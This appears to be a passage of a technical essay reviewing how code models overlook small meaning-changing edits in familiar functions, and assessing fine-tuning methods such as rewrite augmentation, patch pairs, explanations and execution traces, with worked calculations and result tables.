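Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain why a model would rely on fragile cues in the first place. They define a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it tends to match the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has made the worst change δ from an allowed set Δ(x):

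- Useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.
- Robustly useful: E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

E is the average over the data. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so the model learns any feature useful for that, whether robust or fragile. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the highest loss that an allowed change to that example can cause, which penalises fragile features.

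To test this account, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to images so that a standard classifier assigned them to a different class, and then relabelled them with that class. Every label in the resulting training set looked wrong to people. A new model trained on this set still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the fragile features must carry real information. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that these features are useful predictors, not just a product of overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues also removed the fragile features from the training images as far as they could. Ordinary training on those images then produced a fairly robust model.

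The familiar shape of a function is a useful but fragile feature in much the same sense. Suppose a model answers questions about vowel tests, and the true answer to half of them is True. Let y be the true answer and f(x) the answer that a normal vowel test would give, with True as +1 and False as −1. If an alteration changes the true answer to a fraction r of the questions in each half, then E[y · f(x)] = (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r. With r = 0.1%, the feature has a usefulness of 0.998, while a model that read every string perfectly would reach 1. Ordinary training therefore gives almost no extra reward for reading every string. If developers removed the bias by fine-tuning and then continued training on ordinary code, that training would do little to stop the model from relearning it.

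The match with images isn't exact. In the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, a small change flips the feature but not the true class, whereas an altered code pattern changes the true answer but leaves the feature the same. Tramèr and colleagues call the feature in this second case overly robust, and suggest that such features arise because datasets are too clean. MNIST, for example, contains tidy, centred digits, and hardly any are a few pixels away from being a different digit. Published code is probably clean in a similar way, since programmers tend to notice and fix mistakes such as a vowel test that lacks a letter.

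Changing the training objective may not make up for missing examples. Jacobsen and colleagues trace excessive invariance to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which doesn't push a model to use every relevant feature once a few predict the label. They designed an alternative loss and proved that it preserves the relevant information even when the data change. The proof assumes that features the model leaves unused don't become more informative after the change. Altered patterns violate this assumption. If every vowel test in training contains a 'u', checking for that letter doesn't help predict the label, but once someone deletes the 'u' from a test, its absence determines the answer.

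The feature account also fits the suggestion that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini share errors because their training data are similar. But Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have causes other than fragile features, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

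### Better reading or a lower threshold

If ordinary data keep the bias alive, the obvious remedy is to add many altered functions to the training set. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can appear to work without improving the model's reading. Suppose that 0.1% of the familiar functions in ordinary code are altered. On a quick reading, something in the model raises a flag for 90% of the altered functions and for 5% of the normal ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged function really is altered is:

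(0.90 × 0.001) / (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.8%

More than 98% of the flags are false alarms, so a model will be right most often if it ignores them and assumes the usual behaviour. Acting on them would make sense only if missing an alteration were at least 56 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true for a security reviewer, but ordinary training doesn't weight errors this way.

Now suppose that developers fine-tune the model on data in which 20% of the familiar functions are altered. The same flag then means an alteration with probability:

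(0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 82%

The model learns to act on its flags. If it keeps doing so when it returns to ordinary code, its results on 100,000 familiar functions look like this:

| | Ignores flags | Acts on flags |
|---|---|---|
| Altered functions caught | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Normal functions wrongly reported as altered | 0 of 99,900 | 4,995 of 99,900 |
| Total errors | 100 | 5,005 |

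Only the model's threshold for reporting an alteration has changed. The model still flags 90% of altered functions and 5% of normal ones, as before, and its accuracy on normal familiar functions has fallen from 100% to 95%. If the developers tested only altered functions, they would see the score rise from 0% to 90% and might wrongly conclude that they had removed the bias.

Writing Bayes' rule in terms of odds separates the two effects:

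odds of alteration after a flag = (0.90 / 0.05) × odds of alteration before it

The first factor, 18, depends on how well the model reads code, and the second on how common alterations are in the data. Adding altered functions to the training set raises the second factor, but it raises the first only if the model learns to read more carefully. If careful reading cut false flags from 5% to 0.01% of normal functions, a flag would mean an alteration about 90% of the time even in ordinary code, so further training on such code would reinforce acting on flags. If training only lowered the model's threshold, further training on ordinary code could reverse the change, because the model does better on that code by ignoring its flags.

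Real models don't carry out this calculation, and nobody knows how common altered functions are or whether a model has anything like a flag. The warning experiment by Bernstein and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. A warning that the code may contain deliberate changes should act like a higher base rate, so a model with a usable flag should have caught more alterations and probably raised more false alarms, but on average the models did neither. Either the warning didn't affect how they used the flag, or they had no useful flag. If they had none, training on a larger share of altered functions would help only if the model also learned to read code better.

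Developers can tell the two effects apart by testing matched pairs of altered and normal functions before and after training, and reporting the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately. They can also show the model both functions in a pair and ask which one is altered. A general tendency to report alterations doesn't help on this test, because exactly one of the two functions is altered. A model that flags functions as in the example, and guesses when it flags both or neither, would choose correctly 92.5% of the time both before and after fine-tuning.

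## Fine-tuning on rewrites that keep the meaning of code

Most training that aims to make code models robust uses programs rewritten in ways that keep their behaviour, and teaches the model to give the same answers as before. The training data takes little work to make, because the right answer for the original program is also right for the rewritten one. It is less clear that this training would help with abstraction bias, which concerns edits that should change the answer, since the training data includes no such edits.

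### One label for two programs

A training example might ask what the ten-letter vowel test returns for 'u', with True as the label. A developer can rename `c`, reorder the string or insert a line that never runs, and train the model on both the original and the rewritten code with the same label. The simplest form of this method is ordinary fine-tuning on a larger dataset.

Some developers add a consistency loss, which penalises the model for giving different outputs for equivalent inputs. For a program x with label y and a rewrite T(x), the total loss is:

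L = L_task(x, y) + L_task(T(x), y) + λ · D(p(· | T(x)) ‖ p(· | x))

The first two terms are high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. In the third, p(· | x) is the set of probabilities the model gives to all possible answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the model gives True a probability of 90% for the original and 60% for the rewrite, D is about 0.31.

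A model can bring the third term to zero by ignoring the string, because it then treats every version of the vowel test alike, including the nine-letter one. Only the first two terms can discourage this, and only if the training data include functions whose answers depend on such details.

Models that write code need a different rule, because the right output can depend on the rewrite. If a developer renames the loop variable in the first half of a function from `i` to `b`, the model has to use `b` in the second half. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, call such edits context-sensitive. Context-free edits, such as replacing a word in a comment with a synonym, leave the rest of the function as it was. Their consistency loss compares the model's predictions only at tokens that the edit left alone:

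L_cons = Σᵢ D(p(· | x̃ up to ũᵢ) ‖ p(· | x up to uᵢ))

Here x̃ is the edited program, and uᵢ and ũᵢ are the positions of the same unchanged token in the two versions. For inserted typos and dead code, the researchers switched off the ordinary loss so that the model would learn to handle such text without learning to write it.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of CodeGen, an open model for Python, and tested them on 1,138 programming problems. Their measure of robustness takes the worst result over ten edited versions of each prompt. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, had these pass rates:

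| Training | Unedited prompts | Worst of ten, all kinds of edit | Worst of ten, code-syntax edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 13.7% | 2.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.3% | 20.2% | 2.6% |
| Data augmentation | 45.3% | 28.1% | 27.7% |
| Full CodeFort method | 45.5% | 29.6% | 27.7% |

Data augmentation produced most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning, and the extra loss terms added only 1.5 points. The gain was largest for code-syntax edits such as renaming variables, where ordinary fine-tuning had barely helped. The largest model lost nearly two points on unedited prompts, although the smallest improved by one point. But Zhang and colleagues drew the training and test edits from the same collection, so the results don't show how the models would handle kinds of edits they weren't trained on.

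### Protection against a different rewrite

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested this directly. They used six models that classify C and C++ code as vulnerable or safe, and 11 rewrites that keep the code's meaning, including renaming the function, reordering its parameters and adding comments. For each rewrite, they measured how much accuracy a model lost on rewritten test programs after training on programs without the rewrite, with the same rewrite, and with a different rewrite.

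On CodeXGLUE, a widely used benchmark, rewriting only the test programs lowered the models' accuracy by 2.5 points on average. Training on the same rewrite reduced the loss to 0.7 points, but training on a different one increased it to 3.2. On a second dataset, VulDeePecker, the corresponding losses in F1 score, which combines precision and recall, were 4.3, 0.8 and 5.9 points. Risse and Böhme also averaged the relative changes over the models. By this measure, training on the same rewrite restored 69.0% of the lost performance on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker, while training on a different one increased the loss by 30.2% and 77.5%, respectively.

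They conclude that the models had overfitted to features that the rewrites introduced. For example, a model that has seen the same sort of added comment in every training program may learn to expect it. However, they rewrote every program in the training set, whereas developers usually keep the originals as well. A model fine-tuned only on rewritten code could do worse on other code simply because it saw no originals.

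In another experiment, closer to normal practice, they applied a random rewrite from a varied set to each training program and tested on a rewrite they had left out. This recovered part of the lost accuracy. Some of the protection probably came from training on rewrites similar to the one tested, since the set contained several ways of adding comments and leaving one out still left the others. Earlier studies that Risse and Böhme reviewed had likewise found that training on one method of renaming variables helped against another.

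Later studies of vulnerability detection have not overturned the result. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four rewrites to test programs, including negating conditions and converting loops, and most models got worse. UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average, but it had lost 4.3 points in the CodeXGLUE experiment, more than the other five models. The datasets differ, but how robust a model looks evidently depends on which rewrites the researchers choose. *LLMxCPG*, a newer detector built on a large language model, had lower precision but higher recall after four rewrites of PrimeVul, another dataset. It therefore flagged more functions as vulnerable, although the rewrites had made none of them less safe. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) describes a similar test of fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, with changes such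 as dead code and extra line breaks. Rewriting the test programs measures whether a detector is stable, but measuring whether training on one rewrite protects against another requires a crossed design like Risse and Böhme's.

### Changes to the request

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, ran the largest of these training experiments, though they changed only the English description of the programming task and left the code alone. They made nine kinds of change at three levels:

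- Characters: typos, swapped letters and changed capitalisation.
- Words: added synonyms, substituted synonyms and different inflections.
- Sentences: translation into another language and back, a switch to the past tense and a switch to the future tense.

From each of six base models, they trained 14 variants: one on unchanged data, nine on a single kind of change, three on all the changes at one level and one on everything. The six were really five models, because CodeLlama-7B appears twice, at different numerical precisions. They measured robustness by relative degradation, the share of a model's clean score that it loses when the request changes:

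RD = (clean − changed) / clean

The table gives averages over the six models on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. The last row is for the variants trained on everything.

| Training | Clean pass rate | Pass rate on changed requests | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Unchanged data | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Changed data | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 65.4 of the 70 points by which relative degradation fell. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the changed data. Relative degradation fell by another 4.6 points, but the pass rate on changed requests rose by only half a point, less than one problem out of the 161 in the test, and the clean pass rate fell by a full point. Because relative degradation also improves when a model does worse on clean requests, it overstates the benefit of the training when used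 alone. The benefit also varied between models. CodeLlama-7B rose from 25.4% to 29.3% on changed requests at full precision, while DeepSeek-Coder fell from 45.2% to 42.4%.

Whether mixed changes beat single ones depends on the comparison. Across the six models, training on the full mixture improved relative degradation about as consistently as training on character-level changes, with effect sizes of 0.65 and 0.64. Sentence-level training had no clear effect. Liu and colleagues did not generally test the mixed models on one level of change at a time, because they considered mixed noise more realistic. The exception is StarCoderBase-1B:

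| Training of StarCoderBase-1B | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged data | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Character level | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Word level | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Sentence level | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| All levels mixed | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

The mixed model did better than the specialised one on character and word changes, and slightly worse on sentence changes. It matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning in every column. When models were trained at one level and tested at another, four of the six results were worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. This resembles what Risse and Böhme found for code, although it comes from one small model and some of the differences are tiny.

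Changing 50% to 70% of the examples gave the best balance. Doubling the dataset helped most models, but tripling it brought little further improvement. Liu and colleagues tested mainly on Python, and performance dropped noticeably in preliminary tests on Java and C++.

These results are useful for people who make typos when they ask for code. They are only indirect evidence about abstraction bias, because a model could learn to handle badly worded requests without reading programs more carefully.

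### Edits that call for a response

Some meaning-preserving edits do require the model to notice what changed. Ren, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code Understanding in Large Language Models through Concept-Aware Consistency Learning*, train models to complete functions whose opening lines have been edited. With the vowel test, the edited opening might be:

```
def is_vowel(c):
    if c not in "aeiouAEIOU":
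        return
```

The `not` changes the correct next word from True to False, and the rest of the function then has to return True for the vowels. The edit preserves the function's meaning only if the model changes what follows.

The method, ProCURE, uses five kinds of edit. One flips an if-else statement, as in the example. Another alters the link between where a variable gets its value and where the program uses it, and a third swaps statements that don't depend on each other. The other two rename variables, either by giving them random names or by shuffling the existing ones. All five are meant to preserve the program's overall behavior.

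GPT-5 made the edits, and the researchers filtered them automatically, partly by running tests. This gave 33,203 edited programs from 8,285 originals, half for training and half for testing. The loss for an edited program has two parts:

L_edit = −Σⱼ δⱼ · log P(oⱼ | earlier tokens) − λ · Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ δₖ · |Mⱼₖ|

The value δⱼ is 1 if the edit affects token oⱼ and 0 otherwise, so the first part trains the model on exactly the tokens that have to change. Mⱼₖ is the model's attention to token k when it writes token j, and the second part rewards attention to the edited places. Despite the method's name, neither part compares the model's outputs for the two versions, which is what a consistency loss usually does.

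Ren and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their consistency score leaves out problems that a model fails in every version, and gives the share of the rest that it solves in every version. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Training | Pass rate on original problems | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.4% | 33.4% |
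| CodeFort | 58.0% | 42.9% |
| ProCURE | 63.4% | 49.5% |

The reported gain of 17.9 points is relative to the untrained models. The gain over CodeFort is 6.6 points, and ProCURE had the advantage of training on the kinds of edit that appeared in the test. The consistency score also tends to rise when a model gets better at programming, and the pass rate on the original problems rose by 18.3 points. However, the loss does seem to matter, because training on the same data without either of its special parts gave a score of only 38.3%.

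ProCURE is more relevant to abstraction bias than renaming alone, since a model that overlooks a small word like `not` will write the wrong completion. But the task description always gives the intended behaviour, and training rewards the model for making the code fulfil it. Someone who asks what the nine-letter vowel test returns for 'u' wants to know what the code does, even if its author intended something else. Ren and colleagues did not test questions like this, and a model that has learned to complete code according to its purpose might still answer True.

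Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEMREP*, have the model write the equivalent programs itself. In the first stage of training, a model receives a program C and produces a different version C′. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, then uses:

R = α · [C′ compiles] + β · [C′ gives the same outputs as C on the tests]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers reject exact copies but accept versions that only add comments or rename variables. In the second stage, the model learns to edit programs as instructed and receives a further reward for making the requested change. When it later gets an editing task, it first writes an equivalent program and then edits that program.

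Li and colleagues compared SemRep with a version of the same 32-billion-parameter model whose whole training budget went to editing. They tested the models on real editing requests, changing the comments, syntax and format of the code. SemRep gave the same result before and after these changes on 88.9% of tasks, compared with 75.0% for the editing-only model, 76.9% for the model without this extra training and 83.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini. The advertised 6.7% gain in robustness matches the relative difference from o4-mini. The gain over the editing-only model is 13.9 percentage points.

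However, SemRep's average success rate was no more stable than the comparison model's. It fell from 57.4% to 53.7%, while the comparison model's fell from 53.7% to 50.9%. SemRep's results changed on fewer tasks, but its net loss was about as large. Some of the changes could be chance, because a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. SemRep also rewrites each program before editing it, so its consistency may come partly from that extra step and not only from the training.

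### When a rewrite breaks the program

If training protects mainly against rewrites like those it included, the natural response is to include more kinds. But *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, describes a dilemma between fidelity and diversity, because more varied and complex rewrites are more likely to break the program or change its meaning. According to the survey, getting the balance wrong can make a model worse on ordinary code or leave it unprotected against new attacks.

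In the ProCURE experiments, GPT-5 rewrote programs from CodeContests, a collection of competition problems. It produced a valid random renaming for 99.5% of programs, needing 1.08 attempts on average. For edits that changed how variables pass on their values, it succeeded on 88.0% of programs and needed an average of 1.98 attempts.

Faulty rewrites that the filter catches only waste computing time. Those it misses are worse, because the developer keeps the old label for a program that now does something else. If a faulty rewrite drops the 'u' from the vowel test and the label for 'u' stays True, the example teaches the model the mistake that the training was supposed to prevent.

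The checks in these studies can miss such errors. SemRep treats two programs as equivalent if they agree on the available tests. If the tests for a vowel function use ten different letters chosen at random from the 52, there is an 81% chance that they omit lower-case 'u', and the nine-letter version would then earn the full reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that poor test coverage can lead the model to preserve only part of a program's behaviour.

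ProCURE's filter has a different weakness. It accepts some edits without running the code if the control-flow graph, a map of the possible paths through a program, stays the same. Deleting a letter from a string doesn't change the paths, so the filter could accept the deletion unless it also compares the text of each statement. Human reviewers confirmed 98.5% to 99.5% of a sample of accepted edits, but even a 1% error rate would leave about 330 faulty programs in the dataset.

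Developers can avoid most of these errors by using simple rules, such as consistent renaming, that are almost certain to preserve meaning. But these rules produce less varied rewrites, which limits the range of deceptive code that the training protects against.

### What rewriting can do for abstraction bias

Training on renamed programs might weaken abstraction bias a little by teaching the model not to rely on a function's name, but most of the bias that Bernstein and colleagues measured doesn't depend on names. Training on programs with rewritten structure could make the model rely less on a function's usual shape and more on what it computes. It could equally teach the model to ignore small differences between similar functions, which is the tradeoff that Tramèr and colleagues found in image models.

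A test with meaning-changing edits could distinguish these outcomes, and among these studies Risse and Böhme came closest to running one. They collected about 13,100 vulnerable C functions and paired each with the version its programmers later repaired. A repair changes the code's meaning, so a good detector should change its answer from vulnerable to safe. The six models, trained on the standard dataset, were right on 65.7% of ordinary test functions but only 43.4% of these pairs.

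A model that ignored every repair would give both versions the same answer and score exactly 50%. Since the models scored below that, they must have changed their answers after some repairs, but more often in the wrong direction than the right one. When Risse and Böhme trained them on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions instead, accuracy on new pairs rose to 59.8%, but accuracy on the ordinary test functions was only 55.9%. A manual check confirmed a vulnerability in only 68 of 100 functions that the dataset listed as vulnerable. Such label errors lower the scores a model can reach, but they don't readily explain a result below 50%.

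Risse and Böhme did not give this test to the models they had trained on rewrites, so it can't show whether that training made the models better or worse at noticing a repair. The other training experiments measured how well a model performs when the intended behaviour stays the same. A model with severe abstraction bias could still do well on such tests, so even a large improvement in consistency doesn't show that any of these methods removed the bias.

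## Fine-tuning on altered pairs, explanations and program execution

Some training methods reward a model for changing its answer when a small edit changes what the code does. The training data can be pairs of nearly identical programs with different labels, written explanations of why a program is safe or unsafe, or records of what programs do when they run. Most of the evidence on pairs and explanations comes from vulnerability detection, because security patches provide many small edits that change whether code is safe.

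### Vulnerable functions and their patches

A training pair consists of a function before its patch, labelled vulnerable, and the same function after it, labelled safe. A model that ignores the patch gives both versions the same label and gets one wrong, so the ordinary loss already trains it to find the difference. The ten-letter and nine-letter vowel tests would make the same kind of pair for a model that predicts outputs.

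*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* compares this training with an easier alternative. The researchers merged three public collections of C and C++ code (DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEFixes) and built two datasets that share the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. The paired set adds 19,418 patched versions of those functions, while the unpaired set adds 19,418 unrelated safe functions. They fine-tuned five open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on 90% of each set and tested them on the rest.

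The table gives their F1 scores. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable and recall R is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags.

| Model | Trained and tested on pairs | Trained and tested on unpaired code | Trained on unpaired code, tested on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.1% | 83.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66.4% | 83.9% | 72.9% |
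| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 65.5% | 78.2% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 58.9% | 82.1% | 72.7% |

The models trained on unpaired code called nearly every function in the paired set vulnerable, flagging on average 97.3% of the vulnerable functions and 94.6% of the patched ones. About 56% of the functions in that set are vulnerable, so a program that called everything vulnerable would have a precision of 56%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 72%. The higher scores of these models in the last column therefore don't show that training on unrelated code is better preparation for patches.

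Training on pairs cut the false alarms on patched code to 61.0%, but recall fell to 70.5%. The gap between the two rates grew from under 3 points to 9.5, so the models learned a little about patches. However, their average accuracy was 57.0%, about what they would have scored by always answering "vulnerable". On the unpaired test set of ordinary code, they flagged 76.2% of the vulnerable functions and 75.7% of the safe ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Risse and Böhme's detectors showed a milder form of the same trade-off when trained on pairs.

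The 94.6% figure may overstate how often such models miss patches in new code. Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, and a model tested on the same ones twice should have the same recall. But the models trained on unpaired code had an average recall of 83.4% on the unpaired test set and 97.3% on the paired one, so the two test sets must contain largely different vulnerable functions. If the researchers split the datasets separately, most of the vulnerable functions in the paired test set would also have been in the unpaired training set. A model could then have recognised a patched function as a near copy of one it had learned to call vulnerable. That would be direct evidence that a familiar function can hide an edit, but weaker evidence about functions the model has never seen.

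In another experiment, the researchers kept only complete pairs, where guessing scores 50%, and sorted them by how similar the two versions were. They measured similarity with CodeBLEU, which combines matching text, syntax and data flow, and equals 1 for identical programs. After training on such pairs, the five models averaged 61.7% accuracy when the similarity was between 0.75 and 0.80, but only 53.2% when it was above 0.95. The researchers acknowledge that small edits are harder for any reader to judge, and the correlation between similarity and accuracy across individual functions was weak (between −0.03 and −0.07). Still, altered patterns such as the nine-letter vowel test fall in the high-similarity range, where accuracy after this training was lowest.

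### When the patch looks more dangerous

Some detectors, including those that Risse and Böhme tested, do worse on pairs than if they had ignored the patch. Bian, Li and colleagues found a likely reason in *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026). They tested four widely used code models on 564 pairs from PrimeVul, and the models gave the higher probability of being vulnerable to the patched version more often than to the vulnerable one. Counting ties as half, the models ranked only 41.9% to 45.6% of the pairs correctly.

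Patches tend to add checks, and 475 of the 564 patched functions were longer than the originals. In the training data, however, longer functions are more likely to be vulnerable, with a rate of 0.27% in the shortest fifth and 9.38% in the longest fifth. The models had apparently learned to treat long functions as vulnerable, which is itself a structural bias. To test this, Bian and colleagues took 133 pairs in which the patched version was longer and added unrelated comments to the vulnerable version, which left the program itself unchanged. The models ranked 12% to 28% of these pairs correctly before the change, and 59% to 91% once the comments made the vulnerable version longer.

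Training on pairs did not automatically correct this. An earlier method, SVulD, uses contrastive learning to push a model's internal representations of the two versions apart, but it doesn't specify which version should get the higher probability. Its two variants ranked 37.7% and 39.7% of the pairs correctly. Bian and colleagues instead added a loss that depends on the order:

L_pair = log(1 + exp(−(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻))))

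Here f is the model's score for "vulnerable" before conversion to a probability, x⁺ is the vulnerable version and x⁻ the patched one. If the model gives both the same score, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the vulnerable version scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

The full method, CFVul, also splits long functions into overlapping windows, because a standard detector built on CodeBERT, a small model suited to classifying code, processes only the first 510 tokens and can miss the patch. When CFVul classifies a function, it replaces the function's actual length with each of a fixed set of reference lengths and averages the results. With CodeBERT, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose from 41.9% to 59.4%.

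This gain came mostly from removing the length bias, and there is little sign that the model got better at understanding patches. When the researchers padded the vulnerable versions with real comments until both versions had the same length, the original CodeBERT ranked 83% of the 133 pairs correctly and CFVul 80%. With other kinds of padding, CFVul was better in two cases and worse in one. Removing one structural bias can therefore greatly improve a model's results on pairs without improving its understanding of the edit.

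On PrimeVul, F1 fell from 0.225 to 0.193. The same trained model scored 0.229 when the researchers let it use the actual lengths again, but it then ranked only 39.4% of the pairs correctly. F1 fell on PrimeVul because the model had given up length, a clue that works on ordinary test data. F1 also fell on MegaVul but rose slightly on BigVul and ReVeal. Giving the pair loss more weight raised the ranking score on PrimeVul to 64.3%, but F1 dropped to 0.154.

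To measure what the patched versions contribute, Bian and colleagues removed all the patched functions from the BigVul training set and retrained CodeBERT on the rest, without CFVul. The share of correctly ranked pairs fell from 60.2% to 47.8%, while F1 stayed at 0.572. Even plain training on both versions had therefore improved the model's ranking of pairs, although the usual score, F1, did not reflect the improvement.

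Real patches cover only the mistakes that programmers have found and fixed. *VISION* (2025) describes training data that includes counterfactuals, which are versions of functions changed just enough to flip their labels. For example, one edit makes a safe function vulnerable by weakening its input validation. The method edits both safe and vulnerable functions and balances the labels, so a model can't do well just by favouring one label.

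Counterfactuals of this kind are easier to make for abstraction bias than for security. Running an altered vowel test gives the right answer, but an edit meant to create a vulnerability may do nothing if another part of the program performs the same check. The experiments on patches therefore have unreliable labels, a problem that training on altered patterns can avoid.

### Learning to explain the verdict

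A label shows that the two versions differ in safety but not why. For a second round of training, *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to write a step-by-step explanation for every function. The five smaller models then learned to produce an explanation followed by a verdict. This training rewards both reaching the right answer and writing out reasons like GPT-5.4's.

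The table shows the averages over the five models, first without explanations in the training data and then with them.

| Training set → test set | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs → pairs | 70.5% → 52.4% | 61.0% → 46.9% | 65.0% → 55.8% |
| Unpaired → pairs | 97.3% → 60.4% | 94.6% → 55.8% | 72.6% → 59.4% |
| Unpaired → unpaired | 83.4% → 58.2% | 24.7% → 25.6% | 82.3% → 64.9% |
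| Pairs → unpaired | 76.2% → 53.2% | 75.7% → 51.1% | 65.6% → 54.7% |

The researchers stress the second row, where false alarms on patched code fell by almost 39 points, and conclude that explanations made the models more robust to a change of dataset. But the share of vulnerable functions that the models flagged also fell, by 37 points. The change was mostly a higher threshold for calling code vulnerable, an effect illustrated by the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, and the models became only slightly better at telling the two versions apart. After training on pairs, explanations made the models worse at separating vulnerable functions from patched ones, as the gap between the rates at which they flagged the two shrank from 9.5 points to 5.5.

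There is better evidence that explanations made the models more stable under meaning-preserving rewrites. When the researchers applied seven such rewrites to the test functions, F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for models trained without explanations, but mostly by no more than 1.1 points for models trained with them. This stability doesn't mean much on the paired set, because a model close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. It means more on the unpaired set, where the models trained with explanations still flagged vulnerable functions more than twice as often as safe ones.

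The lower F1 may be a side effect of this robustness, but the results only partly fit that explanation. If the model stopped relying on what vulnerable code usually looks like, its F1 should fall on unpaired data, where appearance is a good guide, and it did fall there by 17 points. F1 should have fallen little on the paired data, where appearance helps much less, but it fell by 9 points, and the model got worse at separating the two versions. Unlike Bian and colleagues, the researchers could not switch this shortcut back on to see whether the lost performance returned.

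Weak training data could account for the rest. GPT-5.4 received the label, the type of vulnerability, the name of the project and the programmer's commit message, while the smaller models saw only the function, so its explanations could depend on facts that the smaller models could not find. Bian and colleagues cite earlier work in which most functions could not be judged without more context. Some labels are also wrong, and for those functions GPT-5.4 had to argue for a false conclusion. Training on such explanations may teach a model to sound thorough without giving it evidence for its verdict.

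A language model compared the wrong explanations with GPT-5.4's versions and sorted them into eight types of error. For Qwen2.5-Coder, trained on unpaired code and tested on pairs, 32.0% of the false alarms came from misreading the order in which the code runs or which branches it takes, and 17.7% from wrong beliefs about library functions. The same two errors accounted for only 6.1% and 5.2% of the vulnerabilities it missed. The classification depends on one model's judgement, but closer attention to the lines should prevent errors such as misread control flow.

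*R2Vul* (2025) tries to make the explanations more useful by having a teacher model write two for each function, one for the correct label and one for the opposite label. Reinforcement learning can use the contrast to teach a smaller model which argument is sound as well as which label is correct. For the nine-letter vowel test, a flawed explanation might begin by stating that this is the standard test for vowels, and training could penalise that step. However, both explanations are about the same program, so the method doesn't by itself show the model two programs that need different arguments.

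*VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a specialised reasoning model trained on filtered and corrected reasoning from two teacher models. The researchers credit these steps for much of its performance and report that it beat leading commercial models at finding vulnerabilities. This fits the idea that poor explanations, rather than explanations in general, caused the drop in F1. The support is indirect, because the models, datasets and training all differed, and a better overall score doesn't show that a model notices small edits.

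### Learning what programs do when they run

Developers can avoid arguments about what a label should be by running the code. Consider a function that should add the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        s += i
    return s
```

In Python, `range(1, n)` stops before n, so `total(3)` returns 3 instead of the expected 6. A trace records each line that runs and the values of the variables afterwards. Here `s` starts at 0, becomes 1 when `i` is 1, becomes 3 when `i` is 2, and then the loop ends. A model that assumes the usual sum would add an extra step where `i` is 3 and `s` becomes 6. Training on the real trace penalises that step directly, whereas training on the output alone penalises only the final answer.

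*CWM* (2025) describes the largest published attempt to train a model on program execution, the Code World Model from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team. The model has 32 billion parameters and learned from traces of more than 120 million Python functions to predict each line that runs and the resulting values of the local variables. The team also traced model-written solutions to programming competitions, drawn from a set of correct and incorrect submissions, and turned many of the traces into prose.

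The team trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data to measure what the traces contributed. In CruxEval-O, a model predicts the output of 800 short Python functions, and in CruxEval-I, it finds an input that would produce a given output. In SWE-bench Verified, a model fixes real software problems.

| Training data for the 8-billion-parameter model | CruxEval-O | CruxEval-I | SWE-bench Verified |
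|---|---|---|---|
| With GitHub pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| With pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| With pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

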